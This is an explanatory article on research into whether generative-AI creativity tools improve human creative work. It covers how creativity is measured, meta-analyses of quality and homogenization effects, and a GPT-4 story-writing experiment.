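# Creativity support tools built on generative AI: do they improve human creative work?

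## What the tools do and how creative work is measured

A creativity support tool is software that helps a person produce creative work by offering ideas, drafts, variations or feedback. The category is older than generative AI, and some researchers define it more broadly. *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index* (Cherry and Latulipe, 2014) includes anything that people can use in the open-ended creation of new artifacts, such as paints, a piano or a typewriter. Whether a tool belongs in the category also depends on the task. Microsoft Word is a creativity support tool for someone writing a short story but a productivity tool for a clerk merging addresses into form letters.

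Many recent tools, including ChatGPT, run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Related systems make images from written descriptions. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, researchers have run many experiments on whether people produce better creative work with such tools. Their results differ, partly because they measured different things and partly because they compared assisted people against different baselines.

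### From design software to generative AI

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman did much to set the field's research agenda. Shneiderman (2000), in *Creating creativity*, called on interface designers to build technologies that support creativity, based on an adequate understanding of how creative work proceeds. Shneiderman (2002) divided that work into four activities, roughly defined as follows: collect (learning from earlier work), relate (consulting other people), create (making something) and donate (passing it on). In June 2005 the US National Science Foundation sponsored a workshop of 25 research leaders and graduate students. They produced design guidelines and new research methods for assessing the tools, according to MITH's *Creativity and Computing*, a talk announcement from a humanities computing institute at the University of Maryland.

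*Creativity Support Tools* (Shneiderman, 2007) explains why this software is hard to assess. The business programs of earlier decades had clear requirements and convenient measures, such as time per task, cost per transaction and errors per order, but discovery and invention have neither. Shneiderman's design principles therefore focused on helping users explore. Users should be able to search earlier work, collaborate, and keep a history of the alternatives they have tried so that they can go back to one. The software should be easy for novices to start with and ambitious enough for experts. In his account, the ideas come from the person, and these devices, like telescopes and cameras, are "still only tools".

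Cherry and Latulipe built the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire modeled on a NASA workload survey, to fill the gap in measurement. It takes about five minutes. After using a tool, a person rates agreement with 12 statements from 0 to 10, two for each of six factors: exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. The person then goes through the 15 possible pairs of factors and picks the one in each pair that matters more for the task. The two ratings for each factor are added together, then multiplied by the number of times the person picked that factor. Someone who rates exploration 8 and 7 and picks it in four of its five pairs adds 15 × 4 = 60 points. The six results add up to at most 300, and dividing the total by three gives a score out of 100.

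In one of their studies, 16 novice writers who composed short stories together in Google Docs gave the tool an average score of 87.7. All 12 statements concern the user's experience, including satisfaction with the result, so the score doesn't measure how good the stories were. Cherry and Latulipe also warn that a score applies only to one combination of tool, task and level of expertise, and recommend using the index alongside other methods.

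Many researchers have measured only the user's experience. *Beyond Productivity* (Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel, 2025) reviewed 173 evaluations of creativity support tools from 2015 to 2024. About 90% measured user experience, and 50 of the studies used all or part of the index. Only 54% measured the quality of the work, and 15% looked for any other benefit to the person, such as learning or well-being. A tool can therefore do well in these studies without evidence that it improves what people make.

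Generative AI made this gap more serious because the software now supplies part of the content. Singh, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) covered 62 systems in *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity*. They distinguished ordinary support tools, which they described as helping only to carry out an idea, from AI partners that contribute their own suggestions, critiques or ideas. That description understates what older tools were meant to do, since Shneiderman wanted some of them to help people form hypotheses. Cox and colleagues also count AI partners as support tools. This broader definition fits chatbots better, because the same program can correct punctuation and propose a plot.

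People ask these systems for fairly varied kinds of help. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) sorts design teams' requests into five kinds: generating new options, developing an option the team already has, evaluating or choosing, writing and polishing, and a remainder of factual questions and conversation. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that writing is the main use at work in general. Specialized programs offer some of the same functions. The examples in *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?* (2025) include Wordcraft, which can start a story, fill a gap in a passage, and elaborate on or rewrite text, and Dramatron, which helps write scripts for stage and screen.

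Visual artists use image generators to get first ideas, automate steps and refine pictures. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) notes that writing prompts can be slow and frustrating, and that users often cannot tell whether a bad result comes from their wording or from the model. Other systems comment on work that the person makes. *PosterMate* (2025) introduces AI personas that stand in for a poster's intended audience and give the designer feedback. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment with three kinds of AI assistance that leave very different amounts of work to the human. One version of a chatbot rewrote people's ideas, another offered suggestions, and a third asked questions that the person had to answer.

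### What counts as creative

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable, which in practice means useful, effective or fitting for the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the usual reason for requiring value, which is that a meaningless string of letters can be new and still worthless. Novelty also depends on whom the idea is new to. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz had reached it first, because it was new to Newton. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls this psychological creativity and uses the term historical creativity for what nobody has thought of before.

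Philosophers disagree about whether a creative product must be valuable, and whether being new and valuable is enough. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird hold that a torture device so badly designed that it kills its victims at once may still be creative, though it fails even at its own purpose. Others add conditions on how the product was made, for example that its maker did not copy it. These conditions matter for AI tools because a person may paste in a chatbot's suggestion that is new and useful but that the person did not think of, and an experiment that grades only the product will give it full credit.

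Kim and Runco note in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the definition is widely accepted but a rule for scoring it has proved hard to find. If one idea scores 5 for originality and 1 for usefulness, and another scores 3 for each, a plain average gives both a 3. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean instead. With equal weights, this is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, which gives the first idea about 2.2 and the second 3. Maier and colleagues used the plain average. Many other experimenters score originality alone, and Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies, had to accept ratings of creativity, originality or novelty, depending on what each study offered.

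### Two laboratory tests

The Alternate Uses Task is the most common test of divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to an open question. Participants get a few minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object. Researchers can score fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (the number of different categories), elaboration (the amount of detail) and originality. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from the task in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*. A participant from the more creative half of the sample proposed using a fork as a bridge in an anthill, while one from the other half proposed painting with it.

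The test is quick and yields thousands of comparable answers, but it leaves out usefulness, which is half of the definition of creativity. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) gave participants two minutes per object and told them that ideas did not have to be practical or realistic and could even be silly. A high score is therefore weak evidence that someone can design a product that works. Fluency, the number of ideas produced, is also a poor basis for comparing people with machines. In a study by Domanti and colleagues, people who had three minutes per object to say their ideas aloud averaged 15.6 ideas, while ChatGPT-4o produced 43.8.

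Convergent thinking means finding or selecting the one answer that fits best. Kumar and colleagues measured it with the Remote Associates Test, in which a person sees three words and looks for a fourth that connects them. For *shelf*, *log* and *worm*, the answer is *book*, as in bookshelf, logbook and bookworm. Each puzzle has a single correct solution, so researchers can score the test without judges. But the test is narrow, because participants look for a predetermined answer and don't have to make anything or choose among their own half-finished ideas. Scores are also related to vocabulary. Kumar and colleagues first had participants list as many words as they could from a given starting letter in one minute, found that this count predicted the puzzle scores, and adjusted for it.

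Holzner and colleagues' collection also includes tasks closer to working life, such as short stories, product ideas, business concepts and research proposals. Usefulness or fit matters again in these tasks, which raises the problem of who should judge it.

### Human raters and automatic scorers

The most respected method is the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which people who know a field score each piece independently and researchers average the scores. Maier and colleagues asked participants for new uses of car features such as cameras and sensors, and had four people with experience in a large carmaker's innovation department rate every idea. The reliability of their averaged scores was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is considered good for this kind of work. Even experts judge creativity somewhat differently, and the average doesn't show which of them was right about a given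 idea.

Raters can also agree closely while barely separating decent ideas from good ones. The two trained raters in Domanti and colleagues' data reached an agreement of 0.93, but they gave about 94% of the answers a 2 on the five-point scale.

Raters should not know which pieces had AI help, because knowing may bias their scores. Lay readers cost less than experts and are the actual audience for a short story, but they are poorly qualified to judge whether a car sensor could do what an idea requires. When participants grade their own work, as they did in 34 of the studies in Cox and colleagues' review, the scores reflect their confidence as well as the quality of the work.

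Human rating is slow, costly and tiring, so researchers increasingly use software instead. The older approach measures semantic distance, which is how far a proposed use is in meaning from the object (the next part explains the method). Its scores match human originality ratings only loosely. The newer approach trains a language model on human scores. One such system, OCSAI, was trained on 27,217 answers to the Alternate Uses Task, and its ratings have reached a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. General chatbots do reasonably well without special training. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025) found correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 for two models when they saw no scored examples, and 0.74 and 0.76 when they did, though the models almost never gave the top score.

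Those correlations don't show how a scorer treats text that an AI wrote. Domanti and colleagues tested this on 4,813 answers to the Alternate Uses Task, some from students and some from ChatGPT-4o. Human raters placed ChatGPT's originality between that of the less creative and the more creative half of the students. Three automatic scorers (OCSAI, another specialized scorer and ChatGPT-4o itself) all placed ChatGPT above both halves. OCSAI's correlation with the human ratings was 0.59 on the students' answers and 0.28 when ChatGPT's answers were included. When Domanti and colleagues cut every answer down to its core idea, the automatic scorers no longer favored ChatGPT, which suggests that they had been giving higher scores to more detailed answers. But an earlier test by Arora and colleagues also cut answers down to the core idea and still found that OCSAI favored AI output, so the matter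 is not settled. Experiments that use an automatic scorer to compare assisted with unassisted people need at least a check on length.

### How diversity becomes a number

A rater who scores stories one at a time can give high marks to fifty good versions of the same story. Collective diversity (how much different people's work differs) and homogenization (a fall in that diversity) therefore need to be measured separately from individual scores.

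Researchers usually measure how similar two texts are with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This cosine is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The distance between the texts is 1 minus their similarity.

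In a two-dimensional example, one story has the vector (1, 0) and a second has (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Their similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so their distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A third story at (0, 1) has a distance of 1 from the first and 0.4 from the second. The median of the three distances, 0.4, can be used as the diversity of this small pool. If the third writer instead writes a story close to the first, the median falls, even if each story is as good as before.

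Kumar and colleagues used median pairwise distances of this kind, repeatedly drawing seven ideas at random from a group. Maier and colleagues measured the distance from each idea to the average vector of all the other ideas in its condition. The two measures are not interchangeable, and neither can be compared across embedding models. The result also depends on whose ideas are pooled. One person's seven ideas may be far apart and still match the seven that everyone else submitted, so Kumar and colleagues reported individual and group diversity separately.

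Semantic distance as an originality score is calculated the same way as the diversity measure, but it compares an object with a proposed use for it. Domanti and colleagues give the example of using a shovel to fling tennis balls for a dog to chase. The angle between the two vectors is 68 degrees, its cosine is 0.37, and the distance, one minus the cosine, is 0.63. Neither measure captures quality, so a pool of nonsense ideas would score as very diverse.

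### How large a difference is

Experiments use different scales, so a meta-analysis needs a common unit, usually Hedges' g. This is the difference between two group means, corrected for small samples and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean.

In an invented example, raters give unassisted stories an average of 4.0 and assisted stories 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. The difference of 0.4 divided by 1.5 is about 0.27. The correction multiplies this by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people in the two groups. With 100 people in each group, the factor is 0.996 and g is still about 0.27. With ten in each, the factor is 0.958 and g drops to 0.26.

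Holzner and colleagues' analysis found a pooled gain of g = 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of this size means that roughly 61% of assisted people score above the unassisted average, compared with 50% if the tool did nothing. A randomly chosen assisted person would outscore a randomly chosen unassisted person about 57% of the time. This effect is worth having across a large company, though it would be easy to miss in a single writer.

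A weakness of g is that it depends on how widely scores vary as well as on the size of the gain. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the same gain of 0.4 points would have produced a g of 0.5. This means g is higher when participants are similar to each other and lower when raters are inconsistent, even if the tool's effect on people is the same.

### Four outcomes and three rivals

Studies of generative tools examine four separate questions: whether individual pieces are better, whether the pool of work from many people is more varied, whether makers feel that the work is theirs, and what they can do afterwards without the tool. Researchers measure quality with ratings and test scores, and variety with embedding distances. Results can improve on one measure and worsen on another. In Holzner and colleagues' analysis, quality rose with AI help while diversity fell.

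Researchers measure agency and ownership by asking the maker. The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling what happens in the work. Psychological ownership is the feeling that the finished work is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it. Maier and colleagues used five statements rated on a seven-point scale, including one about having made substantial contributions to the idea. These instruments are new, and Cox and colleagues found no validated measure of ownership or agency in the studies they reviewed, only questions that researchers had written for their own studies.

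The fourth, the residual effect, is the gap in unaided performance between former AI users and people who never had the tool, and measuring it requires a different experimental design. Kumar and colleagues had people work through several rounds with or without AI help, play the video game Snake for a minute, and then do the same kind of task with no help. Because the break was so short and the whole session took only 10 to 12 minutes, the results can show immediate after-effects but not what a year of daily use would do.

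Each of these outcomes also depends on what the assisted work is compared with. In the invented example, stories by people alone average 4.0 and stories by people with AI average 4.4. Researchers call this augmentation: a person with AI does better than a person alone. Synergy requires the pair to do better than either one alone. If the AI alone averages 4.6, there is no synergy, and a publisher who wanted only the best average story would leave the person out. The same assisted stories would count as synergy if the AI alone averaged 4.2.

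A tool can also be compared with a third alternative, another person. This comparison is fair because people have always improved their work by talking it over. If people do better with a tool than alone, that may show only that having a partner helps. Domanti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tang and colleagues compared people working with ChatGPT to pairs of people. OCSAI scored the ideas from the ChatGPT condition as more original, but the advantage shrank significantly when the researchers controlled for answer length.

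Of the three comparisons, the one with AI alone becomes outdated fastest. Most of the experiments used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which much stronger systems have since replaced. A better model raises the AI-alone score that the person and AI together must beat, so a pair that showed synergy with an old model may show none with a new one, even though the person's assisted work has improved.

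## How large the average gain is

Several teams have run meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They estimate that generative AI improves the quality of individual creative work by between about a quarter and half of a standard deviation on average. Two teams also pooled results on diversity and found that people using AI produce more similar work, though one estimate of this effect is more than twice the other. Results vary widely between experiments, so an average is a poor guide to what a particular tool will do for a particular group of people.

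### The quality of assisted work

Holzner and colleagues covered studies available by May 2, 2025, including preprints. They searched for titles that combined a word for creativity or ideas with a term for AI, and kept experiments that compared separate groups of people on an established measure of creativity. Only 12 of the 28 papers they included compared people who had AI assistance with people who didn't. Those 12 papers reported 21 effects from 2,798 participants, mostly involving GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

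The average gain of g = 0.27 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.53. The lower end is so close to zero that the result can depend on a single experiment. When the researchers left out one effect at a time, the average ranged from 0.20 to 0.34, and some of the new confidence intervals included zero.

*Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a 2025 preprint, made the same comparison with 141 effects from 44 studies of the previous five years. Its average is g = 0.54, twice Holzner and colleagues' estimate, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.81. An average gain of that size would put about 70% of assisted people above the unassisted average, compared with 61% on Holzner and colleagues' estimate. The two intervals overlap between 0.27 and 0.53, so the analyses don't contradict each other. But a company's decision to pay for a tool might depend on where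 in that range the true gain lies.

Results also depend on who does the rating. *Can Generative AI influence creativity?* pooled 12 experiments with students and found a moderately strong effect in the studies that relied on self-report. Self-ratings may partly reflect the students' confidence. Holzner and colleagues preferred expert ratings to self-ratings when an experiment included both.

### The similarity of assisted work

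Holzner and colleagues estimate the effect on diversity at g = −0.86, with an interval from −1.33 to −0.40. This average rests on six effects from four papers, too few for the researchers to test for publication bias or to compare models and tasks. Without one outlier, the average shrank to −0.66. Another of the six effects comes from a paper that seems to compare people's short stories with stories by 60 language models, rather than test what happens when people get help from AI.

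A larger collection gives a smaller effect. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effects from 19 studies. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper with the same number of studies and effects, reports an average of d = 0.33, where d is the same measure as g without the correction for small samples. A positive number means more similar work. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of assisted pieces would be more typical of their pool than the average unassisted piece. For an effect of 0.86, the share would be about 81%.

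*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) includes only studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who worked alone. The studies date from 2022 to early 2026. Most used language models, so the result may not apply to other tools, such as music software. Some researchers measured similarity with embeddings, and others asked experts to judge the variety of meanings.

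Homogenization was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and weaker in tests of divergent thinking. This may explain part of the gap between the two estimates, since Holzner and colleagues' six effects include research proposals and business concepts but no divergent thinking tests.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small but significant loss of diversity when they compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. A few studies suggest that people's work stays more similar after they stop using the tool. Both results come from small groups of studies, and a comparison of earlier with later work can reflect other changes over the same years.

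### An analysis of all kinds of work

The largest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers much more than creative tasks. It describes a system of AI agents that finds papers, checks whether they qualify, extracts the numbers and recalculates the averages as new studies appear.

The researchers began in June 2026 with two databases and the studies from 12 earlier reviews, including Holzner and colleagues'. For every accepted paper, the agents then followed citations to the works it cited and the works that cited it. The search produced 15,495 records, of which 2,403 passed a check of title and abstract and 420 passed a review of the full paper. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, be peer-reviewed, and report how well people performed a task alone and with generative AI. Studies that only asked people about their experience did not qualify.

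The run of October 26, 2026 contains 1,955 effects from 451 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), a gain called augmentation. Only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone, and they supplied 171 effects for comparing people with AI against the better of people alone or AI alone. On average, people with AI did worse in this comparison (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18), so they did not achieve synergy.

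The automated analysis may contain errors. GPT-6.1 Sol screened the abstracts, and GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, then rechecked 30 randomly chosen papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked, but with a sample that small, as many as one paper in ten could still contain such an error. Vaccaro and colleagues checked another 30 papers per stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

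The pattern matches the team's earlier work on mostly older kinds of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Augmentation was g = 0.64 and synergy was −0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the newer one is close to an independent replication. It shows no sign that people gain more from generative AI than from earlier systems, though the tasks also changed.

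Across 34 effects from creation tasks, the 2024 analysis found augmentation of 0.52, with a wide interval from 0.11 to 0.93, and synergy of 0.19, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. Synergy was significantly higher than the −0.27 for decision tasks, but it was not clearly above zero. The analysis counted any task with an open-ended response as creation, including one that few people would call creative work, in which participants edited AI-written summaries of online posts.

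That hint of synergy probably reflects how weak the AI was. On creation tasks, people with AI beat the AI alone by g = 1.07. Across all tasks, combinations showed synergy when people alone outperformed the AI alone (g = 0.46) and losses when the AI alone did better (g = −0.54). In the 2026 analysis, people alone and AI alone performed similarly on creation tasks. Biskjaer and de Rooij's *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation* also found no significant difference between the two in studies up to January 2025.

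| Meta-analysis | Period and publication rule | What it compared | Effects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | January 2020 to June 2023, peer-reviewed only | Any task; mostly AI that was not generative | 370 | Augmentation 0.64; synergy −0.23 |
| Holzner and colleagues, 2025 | Up to May 2025, preprints included | Creative tasks; mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 21 for quality, 6 for diversity | Quality 0.27; diversity −0.86 |
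| *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, 2025 | Previous five years | Creative tasks; generative AI | 141 | Quality 0.54 |
| de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026 | 2022 to early 2026 | Similarity of creative work; mostly language models | 61 | Similarity 0.33 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Up to October 2026, peer-reviewed only | Any task; generative AI | 1,955, of which 171 for synergy | Augmentation 0.53; synergy −0.35 |

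### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as success. Holzner and colleagues counted only measures of creativity, while *AutoAnalysis* also includes speed and accuracy. A chatbot can save someone an hour on a report without making the report more original, which would raise the average in *AutoAnalysis* but not the one in Holzner and colleagues. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves warn that putting such gains on a common scale doesn't make them equivalent.

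Holzner and colleagues may also have lowered their average by accepting only experiments that compared separate groups of people working with and without AI. Both analyses by Vaccaro's team also accepted experiments in which the same people worked both ways. In the 2024 data, augmentation was 0.74 when the same people did both and 0.52 when the groups were separate.

Some control groups make almost any tool look good. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes community college professor Patrick O'Neill's audit of research on AI in education. In one of the experiments, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. The result can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of studying. Experiments on creativity have a similar problem if assisted participants spend longer on the task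 or get examples that the control group never sees.

The treatment of preprints probably explains less. Clear gains are easier to publish than null results, so an analysis limited to published papers may overestimate the gain. But only four of the 12 papers on assisted quality that Holzner and colleagues analysed were working papers, and each supplied one of the 21 effects. The effects were weighted about equally, with none above 5.1%. For the other 17 effects to average 0.53, the four from working papers would have to average about −0.8. Leaving out preprints alone could therefore hardly have doubled this estimate.

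Finally, the teams handled multiple results from one study differently. An experimenter may score the same stories for originality, usefulness and style, or compare three versions of a tool with one control group. These results are related because they come from the same people, and an analyst who treats them as independent will report too narrow an interval. Holzner and colleagues avoided this by taking one effect from each experiment. De Rooij and Biskjaer kept all the effects and used a three-level model, as did Vaccaro's team. This model separates chance variation from real differences within a study and between studies. It corrects the width of the interval, but the average still depends on which outcomes the experimenters chose to report.

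### Signs of missing studies

Analysts test for publication bias by comparing small experiments with large ones. The results of small experiments vary more by chance, in both directions. If the disappointing ones stay unpublished, the published small experiments will show larger gains than the large ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern.

Holzner and colleagues found no such pattern in the quality of assisted work, though with 21 effects the test could easily miss one. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* reports a risk of publication bias. Both of Vaccaro's analyses found larger augmentation in smaller experiments. A second method, which estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in, added none to the 2026 data, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this isn't conclusive. Small experiments might also show larger gains because they differ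 in other ways, such as how closely researchers supervise participants. De Rooij and Biskjaer concluded that publication bias does not explain the homogenization effect.

Together, these tests suggest that averages of around 0.5 are somewhat too high, but they don't show by how much. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 49 experiments with unusually extreme results, their estimate of augmentation fell from 0.53 to 0.45.

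Research on AI in education shows how unreliable meta-analyses can be. All 39 that Barshay describes found substantial benefits, but O'Neill audited 14 of them and found impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. One journal has retracted its article. He also found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education invited research on benefits. His audit did not cover the meta-analyses of creativity, but *AutoAnalysis* took some of its first studies from reviews of ChatGPT in education. O'Neill also found errors in underlying studies that had passed peer review, so including only peer-reviewed papers is weak protection against such errors.

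### What the average leaves out

I² is the share of the variation between results that chance differences between samples would not explain. It is above 90% in every analysis of the quality of AI-assisted work that reports it. Holzner and colleagues report 94%, so nearly all the disagreement between the experiments they analyzed is probably real. The tool helped much more in some experiments than in others, and in some it made the work worse.

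I² doesn't show how large those differences are. For that, Holzner and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.326, which gives a standard deviation of 0.57, twice the average gain itself. From these figures one can calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would fall 95% of the time. The calculation combines the variance of the effects with the uncertainty of the average, whose standard error is about 0.13:

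0.27 ± 2.09 × √(0.326 + 0.13²) = −0.95 to 1.50

The confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.53 describes the average over all such settings. For a publisher or design studio considering a tool, the prediction interval is the one that matters, and it runs from serious harm to a very large benefit. If the true effects follow a bell curve, AI would lower quality in about a third of settings, raise it by up to half a standard deviation in another third, and raise it by more than that in the rest. These shares are rough because they are based on only 21 effects.

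Results also vary considerably within experiments. In the 2024 data on augmentation, differences between experiments accounted for about 50% of the total variation, and differences between results from the same experiment accounted for 44%. Changing the measure or the version of the tool affected the result nearly as much as changing the experiment and its participants.

This is why Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, objects to pooling every use of AI in education. She compares it to asking whether math education works, when the answer depends on how teachers teach. Her objection applies even more strongly to *AutoAnalysis*, which averages over very different kinds of work. It applies less to an analysis of creative tasks, but even there, giving someone a finished plot is a different treatment from asking them a question about their own.

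### Who gains, and on which tasks

Analysts try to explain such differences with moderators, which are features of a study that go with larger or smaller effects. Holzner and colleagues looked at the participants, the task and the model. Their table of studies also shows which papers each result depends on. Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung's *An empirical investigation of the impact of ChatGPT on creativity* (2024) supplied six of the 21 effects.

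| Group | Average gain (95% interval) | Effects from Lee and Chung |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.65 (0.24 to 1.07) | 6 of 7 |
| Academic participants | −0.06 (−0.48 to 0.37) | 0 of 7 |
| Business participants | −0.02 (−0.58 to 0.54) | 0 of 4 |
| Product ideas | 0.74 (0.13 to 1.36) | All but one |
| Creative writing | 0.05 (−0.41 to 0.51) | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 (0.28 to 0.89) | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-4 | 0.09 (−0.22 to 0.40) | None |

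Three findings are close to being one finding: that only laypeople gain, that product ideas improve but stories don't, and that GPT-3.5 helps more than GPT-4. Lee and Chung gave laypeople GPT-3.5 and asked them for ideas, including ideas for products. The only other paper with laypeople also used GPT-3.5 and asked for product ideas. None of the writing experiments used GPT-3.5, and none of the GPT-4 experiments had participants whom Holzner and colleagues classed as laypeople.

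The surprising result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about the model, because no GPT-3.5 experiment in the set can be matched with a GPT-4 experiment that had the same kind of participants and task. Comparing the two models mostly means comparing laypeople who were thinking up ideas with students, business people and story writers. In the same meta-analysis, GPT-4 working alone produced more creative work than other models, so there is no obvious reason why it should be the worse assistant. People might think harder when a chatbot's suggestions need more work, but testing this would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to a weaker or a stronger model and gives them all the same task.

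The overall average also depends on this group of studies. Because the 21 effects count about equally, the 14 that don't come from laypeople average roughly (21 × 0.273 − 7 × 0.654) / 14, or about 0.08. Holzner and colleagues describe the gain as robust, partly because removing any single effect changes it little, but they never removed all six effects from Lee and Chung's paper at once. That paper was probably one of two that they added by hand, since its title contains "ChatGPT" but none of the AI terms in their search.

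The advantage for laypeople has better support than the other two findings. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, which covers 44 studies, also found larger gains for non-experts than for experts, and for general creative tasks than for specialized fields. But Holzner and colleagues' results don't rule out a gain for experts. The intervals for academic and business participants include a gain of 0.3. The academic participants also aren't necessarily experts in the task, since they include people recruited to do creative writing through Prolific, a website for finding study participants.

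Across all kinds of tasks, the 2024 analysis found no significant difference in augmentation depending on participants' expertise, whether people and AI handled different parts of a task, or whether the AI explained its output. The 2026 analysis, also across all kinds of tasks, found larger gains when people and AI divided the task and when the AI explained its output. It also found that crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, benefited less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so they treat these patterns as hypotheses for new experiments.

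## How AI suggestions change one person's work

Someone who uses an AI tool for ideas writes a prompt, looks at the output, decides whether to adopt, adapt or reject it, and finishes the piece. The pooled averages don't show at which of these steps the tool helps or harms. A few experiments recorded enough of the process to give some idea, and found both help and harm, sometimes in the same piece of work.

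### A starting point or an anchor

Doshi and Hauser (2024) set out two rival predictions in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. The first is that AI ideas should make stories more creative, because they help writers get past the fear of a blank page and offer starting points that can each branch into different storylines. The second is that writers will stay close to the AI's idea, which may itself be derivative, and explore less. Assisted stories should then be more alike and possibly less creative. Both predictions can be true of one story, since a writer may need the idea to get started and then never move far from it.

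The second prediction draws on older research on fixation, the tendency to stay close to an example one has seen when trying to think of something new. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, describe the classic experiments by Jansson and Smith, who gave designers a problem either with or without an example solution. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but the group that had seen the example produced designs more like it. People often copy an example without noticing, and may copy even features that don't suit the task.

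In interviews for *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), one participant felt "a little more creative" with AI-suggested controls but also said they got "a little hooked" on the suggestions. Another said even a brief glimpse of the AI's image influenced them, which they disliked because they wanted to use their own visual language.

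### Eight-sentence stories with ideas from GPT-4

Doshi and Hauser tested the predictions on 293 people in the United Kingdom, whom they had not selected for writing skill. Each person had to write an eight-sentence adventure story set on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet, and suitable for readers aged about 15 to 24. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to three groups: 95 worked without AI, 100 could request one idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five.

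Writers who wanted an idea clicked a button that sent GPT-4 a fixed request for a three-sentence summary of a story on the topic. They couldn't change the request, reply to the AI, or copy and paste its text. The experiment therefore doesn't test prompting skill and mainly shows what people do with an idea once they have it. In the one-idea group, 82 of the 100 writers asked for an idea, as did 93 of the 98 in the other group, who requested 2.55 ideas on average.

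A separate group of 600 people then read six stories each, without knowing which writers had access to AI. Every story received between 9 and 14 ratings on nine-point scales. The novelty score averages ratings of how novel, original and rare the story was. The usefulness score averages ratings of how appropriate the story was for the audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to take it on.

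| Change compared with writers without AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.21 points (5.4%) | 0.31 points (8.1%) |
| Usefulness | 0.19 points (3.7%) | 0.45 points (9.0%) |
| Enjoyment | 0.22 points | 0.38 points |
| Surprising twist | 0.38 points | 0.47 points |
| Similarity to the other stories in the group (0 to 100) | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Similarity to an AI idea (0 to 100) | 4.29 | 4.11 |

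The gains are clear but modest. Judging by the percentages, unassisted stories scored about 3.8 out of 9 for novelty, and five AI ideas raised the average to just over 4.1, still below the middle of the scale. These gains are also larger than usual for writing experiments, since the seven writing effects Holzner and colleagues pooled average close to zero.

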